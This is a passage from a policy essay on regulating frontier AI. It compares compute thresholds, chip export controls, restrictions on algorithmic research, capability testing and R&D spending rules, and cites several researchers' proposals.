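A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but the threshold would then cover more and more small developers, whose models may be no more dangerous than last year's widely available ones. To cover only the leading models, the regulator would instead have to raise the threshold as those models grow.

### Why compute still matters

Substitution weakens these rules, but compute still matters. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that better algorithms let more developers reach an existing level of capability and let those with the most compute reach new levels first. If so, a threshold that covers the largest training runs would still catch most new dangers early, giving governments some time before the same abilities spread. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this view, because the most valuable algorithms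 in their study helped large models more than small ones.

Chips are also much easier to control than ideas. They are physical objects, a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones, and a large data center is hard to hide, whereas an algorithm can spread in a conversation. Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore recommended in 2024 that regulators use training compute as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination, not as a measure of risk in itself.

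*Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes a middle position on China, citing DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that hardware controls cannot completely stop progress. That is true, but controls can still be worthwhile if they only delay a rival. Whether a delay of a few months justifies them depends on how the country imposing them uses the time.

### Covering algorithms or measuring capability

Some researchers want to restrict algorithms too. In 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed an international agreement that would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and prohibit some research into more efficient methods, because a cap on compute alone would become less effective as methods improved. Such a ban would be very hard to enforce. Barnett's study of past algorithmic innovations found that developers limited to eight H100s each could still have made about half of them. Inspectors would have to monitor small experiments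 and published papers as well as data centers, and much of this research has harmless uses.

Regulators can instead test what a model can do. Such tests work whether the developer improved the model with chips, better data or distillation. The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate models below the compute threshold on other grounds, including their capabilities and number of users. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and by then the developer may be using it internally. Tests can also miss abilities that only appear with better prompts or more compute per answer, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to look for them.

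A third proposal is to regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this kind of rule in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. One advantage is that when developers replace one input with another, most substitutes cost money and so still count toward the total. But a spending rule would not cover a cheap distilled model, and accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research. The rule would work best alongside capability tests for models from smaller companies.
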